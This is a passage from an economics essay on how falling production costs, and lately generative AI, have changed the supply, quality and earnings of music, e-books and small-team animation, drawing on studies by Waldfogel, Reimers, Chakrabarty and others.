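The number of new music releases in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008. To value that increase, Aguiar and Waldfogel had to work out which third of the songs would have been released anyway. They had sales figures for nearly 4 million digital tracks in 17 countries.

They began with a model in which each person decides every month whether to buy a song and, if so, which one. A song's share of the market shows its average appeal, δ. Another number, σ, measures how readily buyers swap one song for another. They put it at about 0.75 by comparing small countries with large ones, where more songs are on sale. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, is then

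CS = (B/α) × ln(1 + A^(1−σ))

where A is the sum of e^(δ/(1−σ)) over all songs, B is the size of the market and α is how strongly price puts buyers off. Every song adds something to A, but a hit adds far more than a flop. The logarithm means that a further song is worth less when buyers already have plenty of good ones.

Next they estimated what an investor could have known before release. They used songs from 2010 to relate appeal to facts such as the artist's past sales, genre and record label, then applied the result to songs from 2011. These forecasts explained 32 percent of the variation in how well the 2011 songs did.

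Finally, they removed two-thirds of the new 2011 songs from the American market in two ways. Removing the songs with the worst forecasts, which investors would probably have turned down at the old costs, reduced consumer surplus by $10.09 million. Removing the songs that actually sold worst, as a store with limited shelf space would, reduced it by only $0.51 million. By this estimate, the random long tail was worth almost 20 times as much as the ordinary one.

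The gain from all the additional songs released since 2000 was small, about $43 million in 2011, when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music. A listener who never got to hear a good new song still had about two million others to choose from.

The ratio barely changes with σ but depends heavily on how well investors can forecast. If forecasts explained 43 percent of the variation instead of 32, the ratio would drop to 7.6. (An earlier version of Aguiar and Waldfogel's paper put the ratio at more than 15.) A label's staff hear the demo and meet the band, so they may well forecast better than a formula. Including the label's identity in the formula captures some of that knowledge but probably not all, which suggests the true ratio is below 20.

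In *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, Waldfogel (2022) repeated the analysis for other industries with rougher data. For films and television, he had to use the number of people who rated a title on IMDb in place of sales, and for books he had only bestseller lists.

| Industry | Variation in success that forecasts explain | Random long tail as a multiple of the ordinary one |
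|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | 19.8 |
| Television | 11% | 12.9 |
| Books | 22% | 8.6 |
| Movies | 57% | 3.8 |

Music has the highest multiple partly because obscure tracks sell so little that its ordinary long tail is tiny. Movies are the most predictable of the four, even though the remark "nobody knows anything" was about Hollywood. Waldfogel notes that the major studios invest in expensive, fairly safe films, often sequels, while small films are hard to predict. Cheaper animation would mainly add small films, so the average for all movies may understate the effect of cheaper animation.

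Waldfogel also estimates that about half of television's "sales" go to shows that digitization made possible, compared with about a tenth for movies and books. These shares are much larger than the gain in the music study, but unlike that gain, they count all spending on the new works, including money people would otherwise have spent on other works.

### When the newcomers are worse

The music estimate covers songs that people released. A new tool may attract a different group of creators, and the gain then depends on the average quality of their work and how much that quality varies.

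Suppose that the quality of releases follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the public notices only the best 100. With 1,000 releases, the 100th best is at the edge of the top 10 percent and scores about 1.28. If another 2,000 come out and are as good as the first 1,000, the 100th best is at the edge of the top 3.3 percent and scores about 1.83. If the new releases are worse on average, the cutoff is the score that exactly 100 releases from the two groups combined beat. The last column gives the score that the best release has an even chance of beating.

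| The 2,000 extra releases | 100th best | Extra releases in the top 100 | Single best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.83 | 67 | 3.50 |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 1.39 | 17 | 3.21 |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.28 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 2 | 2.38 | 91 | 5.78 |

Tripling the number of releases from 1,000 to 3,000 helps a lot if the newcomers are as good as everyone else. If their average is one standard deviation lower, most of the gain disappears and the best releases are hardly any better. The single best release then comes from a newcomer only about one time in 20. If the newcomers' work is also very similar, the public gains nothing from the 2,000 extra releases.

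The last row shows that variety can more than make up for a low average. Newcomers who mostly fail but sometimes produce something extraordinary are worth more to the public than those who match the existing standard. A tool that gives all its users similar results therefore offers much less than one that lets a few unusual people carry out strange ideas. Imke Reimers and Waldfogel have since studied whether AI has added valuable books or only increased their number.

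The example assumes that the public finds the best 100, however many releases there are. Waldfogel argues that finding good music may even have become easier. If a radio station with 100,000 listeners has to play a song ten times to learn whether people like it, the test takes a million listens. A streaming service can try the song on one person at a time and stop much sooner. According to Waldfogel, 60 percent of the artists in the weekly top 25 of Billboard's album chart also had substantial radio play in 1991, but only about 28 percent did by 2010, so many artists were evidently reaching buyers in other ways. But people don't always find the best songs, because a song that becomes popular early by luck can keep attracting listeners because it is already popular.

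### Did quality actually rise?

After Napster, a program for sharing music files, appeared in 1999, American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half. Waldfogel examined whether music got worse over the next decade, as it should have if quality depended only on how much money labels had to invest.

Quality here mostly means what people choose to use. Waldfogel told the American Economic Association that he was "agnostic on the aesthetic aspects" and gave *Fifty Shades of Grey* as an example of a valuable product that traditional publishers might have dismissed as garbage.

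One measure of quality was an index Waldfogel built from 88 rankings by critics, such as lists of the best albums of a decade, covering more than 16,000 works released between 1960 and 2007. According to NBER's summary, *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), the index declined in the late 1990s and was stable after 2000. The rankings therefore support the claim that quality held up, but not that it rose.

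Two measures of use are more favorable, with music released after 1999 doing much better than music from the 1990s. Waldfogel used American radio play from 2004 to 2008 and the certifications that the record industry gives to albums with sales of 500,000 or a million copies. He adjusted both for the age of the music, because people play and buy less of any music as it gets older.

The radio data are limited because they cover only five years. A song from 1970 appears only when it is more than 30 years old, and a song from 2003 only when it is fairly new, so comparing them requires a good estimate of how quickly songs lose their appeal. The certifications span about four decades, which also makes it less likely that one generation's tastes determined the result.

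Film and television show similar trends. Waldfogel found that fewer than 40 films from 1993 scored 87 or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 100 from 2012, though the number could also have risen because critics reviewed more films. Using viewers' ratings of more than 13,000 American television series, he also found that each year's 25 best new shows improved over time and that the gap between good and bad shows widened, as one would expect if more hard-to-predict projects were reaching the screen.

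Better work doesn't prove that lower costs were the cause. Waldfogel therefore checked whether works that the big firms had presumably passed over made up a growing share of the successes. Independent labels' share of the artists on the Billboard 200 did grow, which is consistent with lower costs being the cause. Waldfogel also found that their share of the weekly top 25 rose from 6 to 19 percent between 2001 and 2010. Independent films' share of box office revenue roughly doubled between 2000 and 2012, to about 40 percent.

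The independent share of music sales depends on what counts as independent. The sales tracker Nielsen classified albums by who distributed them and found a steady share of about 15 percent. The independent labels' trade association classified them by who owned the recording and found a share of nearly a third. The major labels also cut their own releases by more than half in the 2000s, so some artists on independent labels would probably have had a major contract ten years earlier, and their albums would have existed either way. The independent share therefore overstates how much successful music exists because of lower costs.

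### What creators earned

Musicians can struggle even in years that are good for listeners. Waldfogel used the American Community Survey, a large household survey, to see how many people worked in creative occupations and what they earned.

| Occupation | 2000 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | Under 200,000 | Over 300,000 |
| Actors, producers and directors | 200,000 | Nearly 300,000 |
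| Musicians and singers | 200,000 | Almost 280,000 |
| Photographers | 150,000 | Nearly 250,000 |

Total earnings rose in every group except photographers, but average earnings fell in all four. Tax records show a similar pattern among self-employed people in the creative industries. Their number doubled between 1997 and 2016, from about half a million to a million, while their total income rose only by half, from $16 billion to $24 billion. Their average income, adjusted for inflation, fell from $30,000 to about $24,000 by 2009 and then stayed there.

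The tax figures are receipts before expenses, so a musician who now pays for recording that a label used to pay for could have the same receipts and be worse off. The records also leave out anyone who took in less than $1,000 in a year, a group that would include many self-released musicians and self-published writers.

It is hard to say how much of this growth digitization caused. The same sources clearly show the number of Uber drivers jumping within a few years, but creative work grew gradually, and Waldfogel could find no comparable starting date.

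### The objection about livelihoods

More releases can benefit consumers while hurting the typical creator. New artists give listeners more good songs to choose from, but they also compete with other artists for those listeners' money. If releases grow faster than demand, each work receives less revenue or attention, which is called dilution. Consumer surplus measures what buyers gain, but not how artists' incomes change.

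Turkewitz (2019), in *When Economic Theory Fails*, pressed this point, responding mainly to the papers that preceded Waldfogel's book *Digital Renaissance*. Turkewitz argued that copyright pays for time, such as a year off to write, and that this time separates professional work from amateur work. The artists Turkewitz spoke to described conditions "about as far from a 'golden age' as you could get". These conversations are a small and possibly one-sided sample, but the falling averages in Waldfogel's own data fit the artists' accounts.

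Turkewitz also rejected the idea that consumption measures quality, asking whether McDonald's serves the finest food in the land. This is a fair criticism of sales figures, and the critics' index only partly resolves it, because the index shows no improvement after 2000. Turkewitz's claim that people consume more music simply because it has become cheap or free is less convincing. Waldfogel compared newer songs with older ones in the same market, and a general fall in price can't explain a preference for the newer ones.

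Waldfogel's main reply to complaints about earnings is that the mix of people has changed. If 100 musicians earn $30,000 each and 50 beginners join them, earning $6,000 each, the average drops to $22,000, although nobody earns less than before. The household survey offers some support for this explanation. Earnings in the middle and near the top of each occupation were stable, while those near the bottom fell substantially.

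Middle incomes would have fallen if the newcomers had all earned less than existing musicians, so their stability is better news than it may seem. But the survey doesn't follow individuals. A violinist who quit to teach would no longer count as a musician, so the figures can't show how many people digitization drove out. They also end in 2016, well before generative AI could have affected anyone's income.

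Waldfogel also argues that governments should judge copyright by whether new work keeps appearing, and that a fall in revenue alone doesn't show that the law is failing. This is a reasonable test if the purpose of copyright is to supply the public with music. But it doesn't help musicians who can no longer make a living, and it could miss slow damage, since musicians who trained when music paid better may keep producing good work for years.

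Waldfogel is unsure how long the boom will last. He told the American Economic Association in 2017 that low costs were permanent, but that some of the new supply might be a backlog, such as books that people had written years earlier and couldn't publish. Streaming services were also funding a lot of film and television as they competed for customers. Netflix alone had spent $6 billion on content the year before, and Waldfogel thought such spending might fall once that competition ended.

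## What generative AI has done to books and recorded music

Books and recorded music are a useful test of generative AI because writers and musicians could already reach the public on their own. By 2022, distributing a book or a song cost next to nothing, and chatbots and music generators hardly changed that. They reduced the time and money needed to make the work, which for a novel had mostly been months of the author's time. The changes in both markets since then are therefore mainly a result of faster and cheaper production.

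### Three times as many e-books

The number of books released each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025, according to the latest version of the broadest study so far, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, but people read these less than other books. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI books raised readers' consumer surplus "only modestly".

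In the May 2026 version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel explain how they counted new English-language e-books on Amazon, which doesn't publish a total. They searched the store month by month in 30 categories and recorded the number of results. They found about ten million releases between 2020 and 2025. The monthly number stayed around 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Copyright registrations and ISBNs showed no such growth up to 2024, since many people who publish only on Amazon get neither.

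Amazon disputes the tripling. According to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), the company said its own metrics did not show that much growth but would not share them. FlowingData adds that the two economists had expected romance to change most, because it sells, but found that nonfiction changed more. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold in travel, 6.9-fold in sports and 5.3-fold in self-help. Romance roughly tripled, while literature and fiction grew by only about 30 percent. Some of the new nonfiction is of doubtful use, such as an AI-generated biography of Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, that she came across herself.

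To find out which books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through a commercial detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as an AI book unless the detector rated the whole preview as human. The detector rated only about 5 percent of previews as a mixture of human and AI text.

| Year | E-book releases | Share with detected AI | Releases without detected AI |
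|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,287,514 | Near zero | About 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1,758,187 | 23% | About 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1,841,872 | 34% | About 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3,075,328 | 53% | About 1.45 million |

About 90 percent of the growth between 2022 and 2025 came from AI books. The detector found almost no AI text in books published before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. But a preview covers only the opening, so the detector would miss a book with a human-written first chapter and AI-written later chapters. The AI label includes AI-assisted books as well as AI-generated ones. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, 45 percent said they used AI to assist with their work, and many of them presumably still wrote most of the text themselves.

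### How many readers the AI books found

Nobody outside Amazon has sales figures for ten million e-books, so Reimers and Waldfogel used each book's number of ratings as a proxy for sales. When they checked this proxy against sales estimates for older e-books, the correlation was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months. That is strong enough to compare large groups of books but not individual ones.

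Ratings also accumulate over time. The economists recorded the number of ratings for a random sample of 331,360 books on February 6 and again on April 5, 2026. They measured how quickly ratings grew for books of each age and used those rates to project every book's total six years after release. For a book released in December 2025, they projected six years of ratings from about four months.

AI books had about 61 percent fewer projected ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their ratings were about 0.2 stars lower. People might be less inclined to rate an AI book, so Reimers and Waldfogel also compared Amazon sales ranks, and the AI books did worse there too.

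Some authors publish huge numbers of books that almost nobody reads. In the January version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) followed every author in eight narrow subcategories, such as romantasy and US travel. The tenth most prolific author released about 20 titles a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One author had 456 titles in the sample, which had 37 ratings in total.

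By the May figures, the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before the influx. Below the top 200, the book at each rank was somewhat more popular than the book at that rank used to be. In the January data, the 100th-ranked book in a category and month sold about 2,300 copies over five years on average, and the 1,000th sold about 400. The gains were therefore mostly among books that sell a few hundred copies. This is a weak form of the random long tail. AI books vary enough for some to reach the middle of the market, but too few have reached the top to improve it.

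The economics blog Conversable Economist argues that a greater choice of middling books is a modest gain, as long as readers can easily ignore the bad ones. The blogger reads a lot of mysteries, considers a fair number of them middling, and suspects that AI could have improved some.

AI books do badly largely because of who writes them. More than 40 percent of releases by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI content, compared with about 10 percent for returning authors and even less for those whose earlier books had sold well. Among 2025 releases in the narrow subcategories, AI books had 78 percent fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the difference was only 29 percent.

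Both differences were larger in 2023, at 89 and 35 percent. Authors who had already published several AI books did not do clearly better with the next one, so the improvement probably came more from better models than from practice. If the improvement continues, averages for 2023 to 2025 will understate how well AI books do later.

### Why the estimated gain shrank

In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by 25 to 50 percent. By May, the estimate had fallen to 7 percent.

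| Version | What it compares | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January | Actual releases of 2023–2025 with those of 2020–2022 | 21% |
| January | Twice the releases of 2020–2022, with the popularity of 2023–2025 books | 24% |
| January | Three times the releases, with the popularity of 2023–2025 books | 53% |
| Between January and May | Actual releases, as in January | About 5% |
| Between January and May | Three times the releases, as in January | About 10% |
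| May | Releases of 2025 with and without the AI books | 7.23% |

The January calculation used no AI detection, so it attributed every difference between the two periods to AI. To simulate a tripling, the economists drew books at random from everything released in 2023–2025. According to the May figures, about 60 percent of those books had no detected AI. The simulated market therefore contained about 6.5 million human-written books, whereas people had actually published about 4 million. The simulation increased the number of successful human-written books along with the number of unsuccessful AI ones, although the real influx contained very few successful books.

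This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the reduction came before AI detection was added to the calculation. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives the intermediate figures for the same comparison but no reason for the change. It repeats one number from January, a 13 percent loss if the number of books had stayed the same and only their popularity had fallen. The popularity estimate apparently hadn't changed, so the revised calculation must have given less value to additional books.

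In May, Reimers and Waldfogel asked how much worse off readers would be if a given year's AI books disappeared. The answer was 0.44 percent for 2023, 3.26 percent for 2024 and 7.23 percent for 2025. They used the same kind of model as Aguiar and Waldfogel did for music, in which σ measures how readily people swap one work for another. If AI books attract a share *a* of all use, then removing them leaves roughly this fraction of the surplus:

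(1 − a)^(1−σ)

With σ at 0.443, a gain of 7.23 percent implies that *a* was about 12 percent. The gain is 9.8 percent with σ at 0.25 and 3.2 percent with σ at 0.75, but *a* is still about 12 percent. By this estimate, AI books made up 53 percent of the releases of 2025 and about 12 percent of the use of that year's releases, up from less than 1 percent of use in 2023. The loss from removing them would be smaller than 12 percent because most of their readers would pick another book instead.

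Even 7 percent probably overstates what AI added for the average reader. The calculation covers only books released in 2025, but people can also read older books. In this model, an additional book can also never make readers worse off, so the time and money somebody wastes on a bad travel guide are not counted.

### Titles grew faster than revenue

Authors can lose even when readers benefit. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for such losses in self-published genre fiction, including romance, fantasy and mystery. Fans of these genres read a lot and return for familiar plots, so the researchers expected AI books to compete there early.

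The researchers took a random sample of 14,419 e-books published between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales. One of the five largest American publishers gave them daily sales figures up to June 2026. They obtained the full text of each book by asking authors, borrowing from libraries or buying copies, and ran it through Pangram's detector chapter by chapter. The detector divides a text into short passages and labels each one. They counted a book as having "substantial" AI text if more than 25 percent of its passages were labeled anything other than human-written. None of the books had a notice saying whether it contained AI text.

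| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None detected | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's first 90 days on sale, plus any advance orders. Books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, and only 10 percent of the top-selling 5 percent of books. But their share of all copies sold in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By then they also made up 31 percent of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genres.

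Chakrabarty and colleagues call the result dilution. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles with any sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by about 54 percent. Price cuts do not seem to have caused this fall. Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, less than revenue, so the average price must have risen by about a fifth.

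Those growth figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so it starts almost empty and fills up whether or not AI has any effect. Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter and nobody uses AI. Each earns $1,000 in its first quarter, $300 in the next and $100 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000, and in the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books earn $240,000. The number of titles has grown 13-fold and revenue 2.4-fold. Revenue per title has fallen from $1,000 to about $185, although every author earns as much from a new book as before.

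Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the launch-period revenue of books released in 2023 and 2025, counting only those that sold at least one copy. Revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven among books with no detected AI text. The decline in that group is the study's best evidence that human authors lost money, because poorly selling AI books could pull down the overall average but not the average for that group.

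### Other explanations for the fall

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the fall in revenue per book. AI books were already spreading in 2024, yet revenue per book rose for that year's releases, both with and without AI text, and fell only afterward. Perhaps dilution begins only once there are enough AI books, but a change in demand could produce the same pattern.

The group of authors who don't use AI may also have changed. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI, which should have raised the average among those who didn't. New human authors would have lowered it. In the Amazon counts, which cover all categories, releases without detected AI rose by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025, so human writers may also have been diluting one another.

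Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is unlikely, because earnings held up where AI had spread least. In their fantasy, supernatural and horror group, which AI reached latest, revenue per book rose 35 percent among books without AI text. That is a single genre, though, and it may have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

They also compared months and genres with different amounts of AI. Books without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest, and about 63 percent where AI books were most common. Some of this drop would be expected, because a larger group of AI books will take more places even if the books are no better than before. Human authors' lead was about 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more books in Kindle Unlimited, where a new AI book competes for the same subscribers. The researchers describe all these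 comparisons as observational, and genres differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

Detection errors matter less for the main results. In Pangram's own tests, the false alarm rate was 0.04 percent. If that rate applied to each of 250 passages in a novel, about one human-written novel in ten would have at least one wrongly flagged passage and be placed in the group with up to 25 percent AI text, but hardly any would be placed above 25 percent by mistake. The choice of cutoff also makes little difference to these results. With a 10 percent cutoff, the AI group has 24.9 percent of titles and 15.2 percent of revenue, and with a 50 percent cutoff it has 15 percent and 7.1 percent.

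The revenue figures are less certain because Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied the units in their data by the listed price and could not separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited. If some units were loans, the calculation overstates what readers spent and what authors earned.

### Whether human authors lost out

Both studies find that AI books make up a large share of releases but a much smaller share of reading or sales, about 12 percent in each study, and that the gap is closing. The 12 percent figures match partly by coincidence, because one covers all e-books released in 2025 and the other covers three years of genre fiction. Both studies rely on the detector Pangram, so a flaw in it would affect both results.

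They differ on what happened to human authors.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books covered | All English-language e-books on Amazon, 2020–2025 | Self-published genre fiction with some sales, 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word preview | Full text |
| Measure of success | Projected number of ratings | Sales and estimated revenue |
| Books without AI | Number and popularity roughly stable | Revenue per book down in seven of eight genres |
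| Authors' output | Authors from before ChatGPT publish more than they did | Most authors who kept releasing AI books publish more than before |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who started before ChatGPT published at the same rate until mid-2023 and then published more. They add in the latest abstract that these authors' output of non-AI books stayed stable, so the increase apparently consists of AI books. But an author can publish as many books as ever and earn less from each, and some may publish more because they earn less.

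This isn't conclusive, because Reimers and Waldfogel also found that human-written books were about as popular as before. If fewer people were buying each book, the number of ratings should have fallen. But their average covers all 30 categories and includes books from established publishers, so it might not show a loss confined to self-published fiction. Ratings also follow sales only loosely, so a moderate fall in sales could go undetected.

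Journalists have been less hesitant. The Fortune article *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents the flood of AI books as reducing human authors' pay. This is plausible for self-published genre fiction, and the fall in earnings at launch supports it. But the evidence doesn't show how much of that fall AI caused, and it is of little use for judging the effect on authors with publishers or on other kinds of books.

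### AI tracks on Deezer

In music, the gap between what people upload and what they listen to is far wider. The best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own AI detector since the beginning of 2025. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they made up more than half of all new tracks. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that the share passed half in June 2026, up from 44 percent in April.

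AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In this fraud, somebody uploads a large number of tracks, has software play them and collects a share of the royalty pool. Generators make it easier because a few plays on each of 10,000 tracks attract less suspicion than a huge number of plays on one.

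If the 85 percent figure still holds, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, so human musicians lose less than half a percent of the royalty pool to AI tracks. An artist whose music generates $7,300 a year would lose about $33 at the high end of that range. On a service that caught none of the fraud, the loss could be 3 percent, or about $220.

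Deezer's figures make AI music look less popular than AI books for several reasons besides taste. Deezer leaves AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few listeners come across them by chance. It also measures AI's share of streams against all music ever released, but AI's share of uploads against only new tracks. The book studies compare new AI books with other new books. Deezer counts only tracks that are entirely AI-generated, so it leaves out a song with a human singer over a generated backing.

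Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. That makes the low share of streams more convincing, since making AI music look unpopular would hardly help Deezer sell the software. The announcement also cites a much gloomier forecast by CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Royalties lost to AI tracks on Deezer are far below that level, although the forecast covers more than streaming royalties.

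### AI-generated hits

Some AI books have earned a lot of money. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the most successful book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in its first year, for an estimated $643,000 in revenue. Its author received about $450,000 if every copy was a purchase and Amazon paid a 70 percent royalty, or closer to $127,000 if every copy was a 350-page Kindle Unlimited loan read to the end. Each of the top 15 AI books brought in at least $220,000. The sample was random, so there may be bigger AI hits outside it.

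Revenue from the best-selling AI books is in the same range as that of an early self-publishing success. The top-earning author name in the sample had an estimated $1.7 million in revenue from eight AI books in a year. Amanda Hocking, one of the first stars of Kindle self-publishing, sold more than a million copies of nine books in about a year up to early 2011.

It is much less clear that AI was the reason. A book counts as having substantial AI text when a little over a quarter of its passages are flagged, so a person may have written most of it. A fast novelist could also write eight books in a year without AI. Authors who rely on volume seem to do worse per book. One who goes by Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 per book.

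The successful AI books also share more of their wording with other books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 41.6 percent of the text in the 200 top-earning AI books, 37.2 percent in the top 200 books without AI text, and only 19.1 percent in a group of literary prize winners and nominees. AI books with more of these phrases tended to earn more, but the researchers did not find this pattern in books without AI text. The overlap does not show that a book copied from any particular other book.

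Early self-published hits often led to a publisher's contract, as *The Martian* did. Writers of AI books may find such contracts harder to get. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention the horror novel *Shy Girl*, which Hachette dropped in 2026 when an outside analysis attributed most of the text to AI.

In music, a company did sign an AI act. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes lyrics and uses the music generator Suno to turn them into songs by a fictional R&B singer, Xania Monet. In 2025 one of them, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", topped Billboard's chart of R&B downloads and reached its adult R&B radio chart. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with few sales, but radio play requires stations to choose the song. Jones signed with Hallwood Media, a company run by a former major-label executive, after offers that reportedly reached $3 million. Like the musician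 behind Ritt Momney, Jones found an audience before signing with a company, but did so without singing.

A bigger hit came from professional songwriters and producers, some of them connected with a Danish music company, Stellar Music. In January 2026 their folk-pop song "Jag vet, du är inte min", credited to Jacub, reached the top of Spotify's Swedish chart. The compilers of Sweden's official chart excluded it as mainly AI-generated. These industry professionals used AI to replace the singer, whereas the self-published bestsellers of the early Kindle years came from writers outside the industry.

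## Making animation with a small team, before and with generative AI

After YouTube opened in 2005, anyone with a finished cartoon could show it to the public for free, even before the Kindle store existed. But F, the cost of making the film, stayed high, and few people could finish anything longer than a short.

A musician in a home studio records a performance in real time, so a three-minute song takes three minutes to sing, plus retakes. An animator has to build the performance frame by frame. Film usually runs at 24 frames a second, or 1,440 a minute. Hand-drawn animation often holds each drawing for two frames, so a minute takes 720 drawings. The table uses assumed working times for one minute of animation with ten shots and a single moving character.

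| Task | Quantity | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard and layout | 10 shots | 6 hours | 60 |
| Rough drawings | 720 | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Clean drawings | 720 | 10 minutes | 120 |
| Coloring | 720 | 5 minutes | 60 |
| Painted backgrounds | 10 | 8 hours | 80 |
| Total | | | 500 |

That is twelve and a half 40-hour weeks for one minute. A second character who moves as much would add another 360 hours. An 85-minute feature would take 42,500 hours, or about 21 years for one person. At $25 an hour, the wages would come to nearly $1.1 million, not including writing, voice recording or editing.

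Computer animation avoids the need to redraw characters for every frame. An artist builds each character once as a digital model with a skeleton inside, and an animator then poses the skeleton. But the model can take weeks to build, and at a large studio an animator may finish only a few seconds of polished movement in a week. A computer must then render the film by calculating the light and color of every frame. At an hour per frame, one computer needs 60 days to render a minute of film.

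### Small teams before generative AI

A few people made admired films anyway, mostly by choosing styles that needed far fewer hours.

Makoto Shinkai left a job at a Japanese video game company to make *Voices of a Distant Star* (2002), a 25-minute film about a girl and a boy who text each other across light-years. He animated it on a home computer in about seven months. A friend composed the music, and Shinkai and his fiancée voiced the first version. His main expense was probably seven months without a salary. If he worked 60 hours a week, each minute of film took about 72 hours of work, a seventh of the total in the table. He saved time by moving the camera across detailed still pictures and using digital models for the robots. In many shots, nobody moves while a character reads a message aloud.

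The American cartoonist Nina Paley spent about five years on *Sita Sings the Blues* (2008), an 82-minute film that tells the Indian epic *Ramayana* alongside the story of the end of Paley's marriage. Paley animated it alone, mostly in Flash, a program that can move flat cut-out figures. Three friends improvised the narration. Most accounts put the budget at about $290,000. Paley had used songs from the 1920s without first clearing the rights, and had to pay about $50,000 for them before releasing the film online for free.

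Gints Zilbalodis, a Latvian director, made his first feature, *Away* (2019), alone. For *Flow* (2024), about a cat in a flooded world, he had roughly 20 people at a time in Latvia, France and Belgium, a budget of €3.5 million (about $3.7 million) and five and a half years. They used Blender, a free 3D program that took at most ten seconds to render a frame. Even at ten seconds each, one computer could render all 122,400 frames in about two weeks. The animals don't speak, so nobody had to match mouths to dialogue. *Flow* won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025.

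So one person could make an animated feature before generative AI, given skill in several crafts and a few years to spare, but few people have both. Paley bypassed intermediaries almost completely, while Shinkai had a small company to sell his DVD and Zilbalodis relied on public film funds and distributors.

Glitch Productions, an Australian studio, built its audience on YouTube. The brothers Luke and Kevin Lerdwichagul founded it in 2017, after years of making comic videos with Super Mario characters. The pilot of its series *The Amazing Digital Circus*, created by the animator Gooseworx, came out in October 2023 and has drawn hundreds of millions of views. Glitch sells merchandise to help pay for its shows. It licensed the series to Netflix in 2024 but kept releasing new episodes free on YouTube, much as Hugh Howey sold only his print rights. Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026) counts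 the theatrical finale, *The Last Act*, among the year's most talked-about animated releases. Glitch managed without a television network, but it is itself a studio that chooses the shows, pays the artists and promotes the result.

### What the models do at each step

A video model starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a clip that fits a request, which can be text, a picture or another video. The noise is different each time, so repeating a request produces a different clip. The table lists the usual steps of production and how much 2026 models help with each.

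| Step | What a model can do | What people still do | Where the time moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Draft scenes and dialogue | Decide what the story is | Rewriting stock phrases |
| Design | Produce dozens of versions of a character | Choose one and define its rules | Preparing pictures that teach the model the character |
| Storyboard | Sketch panels from a description | Decide what each shot has to tell | Correcting the framing |
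| Layout | Place figures and a camera in a scene | Keep positions consistent between shots | Retrying scenes with several characters |
| Motion | Animate a still picture or follow a rough animation | Time the acting and the jokes | Making rough versions, or generating repeatedly |
| Background | Paint a set in a given style | Check that the set matches from every angle | Fixing doors and furniture that shift |
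| Rendering | Turn rough animation into a finished look, then enlarge it | Judge the look | Removing flicker |
| Voice | Synthesize speech and match lips to it | Act, or direct the actors | Adjusting mouths after a line changes |
| Edit | Assemble a rough cut | Choose takes and set the pace | Watching a huge number of takes |

The best-documented case is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, the Google DeepMind short about Ada, a woman whose neighbors keep her awake. Once the storyboards and character designs were ready, the team tried generating shots from text. According to Google, the results looked like Ada, but the movement was random and often bizarre.

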